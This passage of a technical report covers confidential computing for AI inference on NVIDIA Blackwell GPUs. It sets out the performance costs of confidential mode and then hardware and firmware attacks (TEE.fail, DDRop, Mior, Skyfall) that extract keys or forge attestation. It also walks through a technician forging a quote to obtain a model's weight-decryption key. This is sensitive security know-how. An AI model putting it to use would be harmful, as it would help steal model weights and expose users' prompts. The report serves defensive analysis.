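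Confidential mode can also make it harder to run a model across several servers. Asad and Grunseid report that on their B200 system it blocks GPUDirect RDMA, which normally lets a network card read and write GPU memory directly, so data has to pass through the CPU at each end. VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's next platform, the rack-sized Vera Rubin NVL72, encrypts every bus. The system connects 72 GPUs over NVLink, so fewer models should need more than one rack.

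### What confidential mode costs

The slowdown on Blackwell ranges from almost nothing to more than a third, depending mainly on the software. In the table below, the B200 results come from Asad and Grunseid and the B300 results from Yin and Wang. "Off" and "on" refer to confidential mode. The times are the average gaps between consecutive tokens (words or parts of words).

| Model and software | GPUs | Requests at once | Tokens per second, off → on | Change | Time per token, off → on |
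|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7, patched | 4 B200 | 32 | 2,458 → 2,420 | −1.5% | Not given |
| MiniMax-M2.7, patched | 8 B200 | 32 | 2,586 → 2,493 | −3.6% | Not given |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 1 B200 | 64 | 2,637 → 2,592 | −1.7% | 21.8 → 22.2 ms |
| Qwen3-8B, unpatched | 1 B200 | 64 | 11,137 → 6,805 | −38.9% | 5.5 → 8.3 ms |
| Qwen3.6-27B, default settings | 1 B300 | 128 | 4,522 → 3,550 | −21.5% | 23.6 → 31.1 ms |

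In NVIDIA's own tests of the 397-billion-parameter Qwen model, the loss ranged from 1.0 percent, with 32 concurrent requests and 8,192-token prompts, to 7.5 percent, with 128 concurrent requests and 1,024-token prompts. Employees of companies that sell confidential computing wrote all three studies, and most of Yin and Wang's figures come from single runs. But the vendors publish bad results as well as good ones, and they agree on the main causes of the loss.

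Delays arise when data or commands cross a protected boundary. The GPU's arithmetic runs at nearly full speed: Yin and Wang measured large matrix multiplications at 99.8 percent of normal speed.

Each command from the CPU to the GPU travels through an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds on a single B200. In Asad and Grunseid's test of Qwen3.5-9B with eight requests at once, generating one token for each request took about 185 commands. The encrypted channel should therefore add about 2.2 milliseconds, close to the measured increase of 2.28 milliseconds (from 4.51 to 6.79). Recording a sequence of commands as a "CUDA graph" and submitting it all at once removes most of this delay. In a synthetic test, a full graph reduced the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

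Copies between CPU and GPU are also slower. The GPU cannot read the VM's private memory, so the driver must first encrypt the data and place it in a shared buffer. On a B300, this reduced the transfer rate to the GPU from 55 to 11 GB per second for a single program context. Inference software normally prepares the next step while a copy runs. In confidential mode, the copy blocks the program until it finishes, so the GPU waits, which explains the poor result for the unpatched Qwen3-8B. Moving the copy to a separate thread cut the loss on a single GPU to under 1 percent in most of Asad and Grunseid's tests of a patched 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Yin and Wang recovered 57 percent of the B300 loss by turning off the overlapping scheduler, which raised throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second.

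The same bottleneck slows the first load of the weights. Loading the 59 GiB GPT-OSS-120B model onto a confidential B300 took 287 seconds with the default loader. Yin and Wang's loader, which copies through several GPU contexts in parallel, took 8.4 seconds with the contexts prepared in advance.

NVLink encryption reduces performance when a model runs on several GPUs, and software cannot remove this loss. Encryption reduced the bandwidth of collective operations, in which all the GPUs combine their results, by about 10 percent. Reading a prompt involves much more of this traffic than generating each token, so the loss is largest when answers are short. For MiniMax-M2.7 on eight B200s, with 1,024-token prompts and 32 requests at once, the loss was 14.4 percent with 256-token answers and 1.1 percent with 2,048-token answers. Using four GPUs instead of eight roughly halved the loss at the longer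 length and kept 94 percent of the throughput.

A standard called TDISP could remove much of the copying overhead by letting a GPU access a confidential VM's memory directly over a protected link. Neither group could test it because their systems did not yet support it.

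## Hardware attacks that read protected memory or forge attestation

The user's client and the model owner's key server both assume that the CPU keeps a confidential VM's memory private and that a correctly signed attestation report is true. Since October 2025, researchers have broken both assumptions on current servers. Some attacks require inserting a circuit board into the server. Others require only control of the host's software and firmware, which the operator already has.

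### Attacks through the memory slots

TEE.fail, an attack disclosed in October 2025, uses an interposer to read the traffic between a processor and its DDR5 memory, the type in current servers. In *Poster: TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built the interposer and its recording equipment for under $1,000, using second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron. Earlier work had estimated the cost at around $170,000. The researchers tested their setup on Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and AMD's Zen 5 processors.

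The interposer captures only ciphertext, but these processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Intel's older desktop design avoided this weakness but covered only 512 MB of memory, while the server design covers up to 1 TB.

Repeated ciphertext can reveal a signing key. To sign a message, a program picks a secret one-time number, k, and speeds up the arithmetic by looking up values in a small table. The entries it reads depend on k. An observer who has recorded the ciphertext of each entry can recognize the entries when the program reads them, and so work out k. In ECDSA, the signature scheme involved, the following holds, with all arithmetic modulo a fixed large number:

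s × k = h + r × d

Here r and s make up the signature, h is the hash of the message, and d is the private key. In a toy version modulo 101, h = 20, r = 5 and s = 13. An observer who learns that k = 12 can recover the private key from this one signature. Multiplying 13 by 12 gives 156, which is 55 modulo 101. Subtracting 20 gives 35, and dividing by 5 gives d = 7.

Chuang and colleagues extracted the Provisioning Certification Key from an Intel machine with Intel's best attestation status, "UpToDate". This key certifies the key that signs the machine's quotes. Whoever holds the certification key can certify a signing key of their own and use it on any computer to sign a quote with any measurements.

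On AMD, the team extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, running inside a confidential VM. They do not report extracting the VCEK, the key that the AMD Secure Processor uses to sign attestation reports. The machine was using Ciphertext Hiding, a Zen 5 feature that stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, but an interposer bypasses it. AMD's *SNPeek* bulletin presents this feature as an answer to attacks that exploit visible ciphertext. HyperTheft (2024), one such attack, recovered a neural network's weights from ciphertext patterns.

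TEE.fail removes the reason to trust the GPU's evidence without attacking the GPU itself, because only the CPU's evidence can show that the VM runs the right driver and uses the attested GPU. For this reason, the researchers call the confidential VM the "trust anchor" for the GPU in SecurityWeek's report. An attacker who forges the CPU's attestation quote can run any software. Chuang and colleagues presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, then ran workloads, including a front end for a language model, without TEE protection while passing NVIDIA's attestation.

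DDRop, disclosed in September 2026, alters the contents of memory instead of reading them. It exploits the lack of memory freshness, meaning the processor can decrypt what memory returns but cannot tell whether it is the latest value. Its interposer silently discards selected writes, so the processor later reads old data as if it were new. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists $159 of parts for each interposer, excluding development and assembly labour. Unlike earlier DDR5 interposers, this one runs at the memory's normal speed, which makes it harder to notice. Once someone has installed it, the rest of the attack runs in software.

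On Intel TDX, the researchers used DDRop against the page tables, which determine the physical memory a VM can reach. The TDX module normally clears a new page table before use. If the interposer drops the writes that clear it, the table keeps entries the attacker prepared earlier, which let the attacker's own VM reach any physical address.

What the attacker can do next depends on TDX's integrity mode:

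- In the default mode, called logical integrity, the attacker can corrupt another VM's control data and switch that VM into debug mode. Each attempt has a 50 percent chance of success, so it takes two on average. The hypervisor can then copy the victim's memory in plaintext and restore the original control data, leaving the victim's attestation unchanged.
- The stronger mode, cryptographic integrity, prevents tampering between VMs with different memory keys. But it does not stop an attacker from overwriting the launch measurement (MRTD) of a VM they started themselves.

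The second result matters more for key release, because the attacker can give a malicious VM the MRTD of an approved one. The runtime registers offer little extra protection. Software in the VM supplies their measurements, so malicious firmware can supply the hashes of the approved kernel and inference server in the right order.

DDRop also works against AMD SEV-SNP, though the researchers report forged attestation only on TDX. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop is the first interposer attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system rather than only read its data.

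### Attacks from the host's software and firmware

Several attacks on AMD target the Reverse Map Table (RMP), which lists the owner of every memory page and the access allowed to it. This table stops the hypervisor from tampering with a confidential VM's memory, so an error while the AMD Secure Processor sets it up can undo the protection. *RMPocalypse* (2025) describes one such attack on Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors. The latest attack, Mior, was made public in November 2026.

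During start-up, the Mior attack redirects the Secure Processor's writes from main memory to a device that the attacker controls (*Mior*, 2026). The researchers used a graphics card because it could return the expected values if the Secure Processor checked its writes. Start-up finishes without an error, but part of the real table in main memory remains uninitialized, including the entry that protects the table itself.

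The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes two tests on an EPYC 9135, a Zen 5 processor. In the first, the team enabled debugging on a VM that had it disabled, then read and changed the VM's memory. This worked in all 1,000 attempts. In the second, they copied a harmless VM's measurement into a malicious VM, and the Secure Processor signed reports describing the harmless one. Both worked with Ciphertext Hiding on. The team considers Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected but did not test them.

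Mior requires control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, as well as a PCIe device such as a graphics card. A cloud operator has all of this access, and AMD's threat model treats the BIOS as untrusted.

Skyfall, made public in the same week, requires control of only the hypervisor. AMD's processors find data quickly by predicting its place in the cache from a short hash of its address. *SKYFALL* shows that an attacker can choose an address whose hash matches that of protected data and use the match to leak that data. When a hypervisor deliberately makes a VM fail to start, the processor leaves part of the VM's saved state in the cache, where the attacker can read it.

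In the Skyfall attack, researchers recovered a VM's register contents and a disk-encryption key. To get the key, they modified the test VM's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers. According to The Hacker News, a real attacker could instead step through the VM's execution until the key appeared there. Skyfall does not forge attestation, but a model's data key may pass through the same registers when the VM decrypts the weights. AMD assigned Skyfall CVE-2026-40671.

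In mid-November, AMD listed fixes dated August 12 for both attacks, SEV firmware for Mior and microcode for Skyfall. It planned to give server makers the full platform firmware in November for Skyfall and in December for Mior. Operators must then wait for a BIOS update from the server maker and install it, so many machines will probably remain vulnerable to Mior into 2027.

*Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Intel also disclosed critical flaws in TDX software, in a round of advisories where Intel and AMD listed more than 200 vulnerabilities. Fixes for some of these vulnerabilities were still pending or unavailable.

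The table compares the four recent attacks. "Listed chips" means that the verifier accepts evidence only from processors it has approved individually.

| Attack | Access needed | Effect on confidentiality | Effect on attestation | Could a remote verifier notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail on Intel | Memory slot and host software | Extracts keys from protected memory | Attacker can sign any quote | Only if it requires listed chips and the stolen key belongs to another chip |
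| TEE.fail on AMD | Memory slot and host software | Extracts keys from programs in the VM | No forgery reported | No |
| DDRop on TDX | Memory slot, hypervisor and BIOS | Exposes other VMs' memory in the default mode | Forges the launch measurement of the attacker's VM in both modes | Only if it requires listed chips and the attacker's is not among them |
| Mior | Hypervisor, BIOS and a PCIe device | Exposes a VM's memory and lets the attacker change it | Produces false reports | Not from the report's measurement, but it can reject firmware without the fix |
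| Skyfall | Hypervisor | Exposes register contents, including a test disk key | None reported | It can reject microcode without the fix |

### The dispute over physical attacks

Neither AMD nor Intel plans to fix TEE.fail. AMD states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP and that it plans no mitigation. It gives the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* to an earlier attack by a team that included several of DDRop's authors. Intel leaves its position unchanged in *TEE.fail* (2025) and says the attack extends to fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors. Intel could not easily fix these processors because, according to Chuang and colleagues, it has indicated that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption engine.

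De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that confidential computing is meant to protect data "even from the cloud provider", whose staff can reach the hardware. DDRop requires one brief period of physical access to the server. The attacker might be a rogue technician, someone who tampers with the server during delivery, or an official who can legally compel access.

AMD excluded this kind of attack from its threat model years before these attacks were published, so it has not changed the threat model in response to them. But a customer who buys protection against the operator gets much less than that if the operator can defeat it with $159 of parts.

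The gap matters most where the suspected attacker has physical control of the machine. A large cloud company can guard its racks and limit who opens its servers. When a model owner sends weights to a customer's premises, as in NVIDIA's reference architecture, the customer controls physical access to the hardware. Some blockchain networks accept machines from anyone who can present valid evidence, which gives a malicious participant unlimited time with the hardware. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research.

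AMD also excludes some attacks that require no physical access. It classifies the software side channels in the SNPeek research as known and out of scope, and advises developers to write constant-time code, whose running time does not depend on secrets. AMD's *TDXRay* (2026) repeats that advice. TEE.fail took keys from OpenSSL routines even though they were written in constant-time code. By contrast, AMD accepted as in scope the attack on its processors' internal connections described in *BreakFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026), and issued an advisory for it.

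### A forged report at the key server

Suppose a model owner's policy releases the data key only to image 5 on firmware version 12 or later. A technician has used TEE.fail to extract the certification key from an up-to-date TDX server and copied the encrypted weights from cloud storage.

The technician uses an ordinary computer with no TEE to request the data key. The key server replies with a nonce. The technician writes a quote that contains the nonce, the measurements of image 5, an acceptable firmware version and a public key whose private half the technician holds. The stolen certification key makes the quote's signature valid. A genuine H100 in another computer supplies a GPU report with the same nonce.

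The verifier finds valid certificates from Intel and NVIDIA, no revoked keys, a recent nonce and an approved image, so the key server encrypts the data key to the technician's public key, and the technician decrypts the weights. Putting the public key in the report data does not prevent this, because the technician wrote the report data. The forgery differs from a relay attack on attested TLS, in which the evidence is genuine.

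Limits on outgoing traffic would not help either, because the encrypted weights are already outside and the data key is typically only 32 bytes long. A log of key releases would show an unexpected entry, but the technician would already have the key. If the owner discovers the theft, revoking the certificate protects only later models. A user deceived by the same forged evidence would expose every prompt sent before the discovery, but could keep later ones private.

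### How much the defences help

Requiring a minimum firmware version protects against flaws that the manufacturer has fixed, provided the attacker cannot falsify the version. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, which covers an earlier RMP attack called Fabricked, sets the minimum SNP firmware at version 29 for EPYC 7003 processors, where verifiers should also require a flag showing that the fix is active, and at version 28 for the EPYC 8004 series. After Google researchers found a flaw that could let an attacker load malicious microcode, AMD also made its fix visible in the attestation report.

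Requiring a minimum version does not stop TEE.fail, which extracted its key from a fully updated Intel machine. It can also fail on AMD processors. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the root seed of the VCEK from EPYC Milan (Zen 3) processors using software alone. An attacker with the seed can derive the VCEK for a patched firmware version and sign with it, whatever firmware the machine is running.

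A stolen key can be revoked only after someone discovers the theft. An interposer that only reads traffic leaves no sign in the attestation evidence, and a thief who uses a stolen key sparingly may go unnoticed. Revocation also takes time, because the victim must report the theft to the manufacturer and verifiers must fetch the updated revocation list.

Requiring proof of who operates a machine limits which stolen keys an attacker can use. With *TEE Anchor*, an organization signs a certificate for the unique ID of each of its processors. The verifier checks the attestation as usual, then compares the ID in the evidence with the one in the certificate. A key stolen from a server the organization hasn't certified fails this check even though its signatures are valid, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to that server's processor. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in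 tests on TDX. If the organization loses control of a machine, it can revoke the machine's certificate without waiting for Intel or AMD.

AMD and Intel have their own versions. AMD can certify a signing key for a particular cloud provider, and Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let owners vouch for their machines with a signature. Each works only with its maker's processors, whereas TEE Anchor supports both AMD and Intel processors. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adopting location checks or lists of approved CPUs.

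These checks identify the operator but do not constrain it. TEE Anchor excludes attackers with physical access to the organization's own machines, and it does not stop an operator from running Mior on a server with a valid certificate. Apple's public hardware ledger has the same limit. It can expose a machine that Apple never recorded, but not an interposer in a recorded machine. Apple's second root of trust adds protection where it applies.

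Proof of ownership helps least when the weights are on a customer's premises, because the certificate would correctly name the customer, whom the model owner is trying to keep out.
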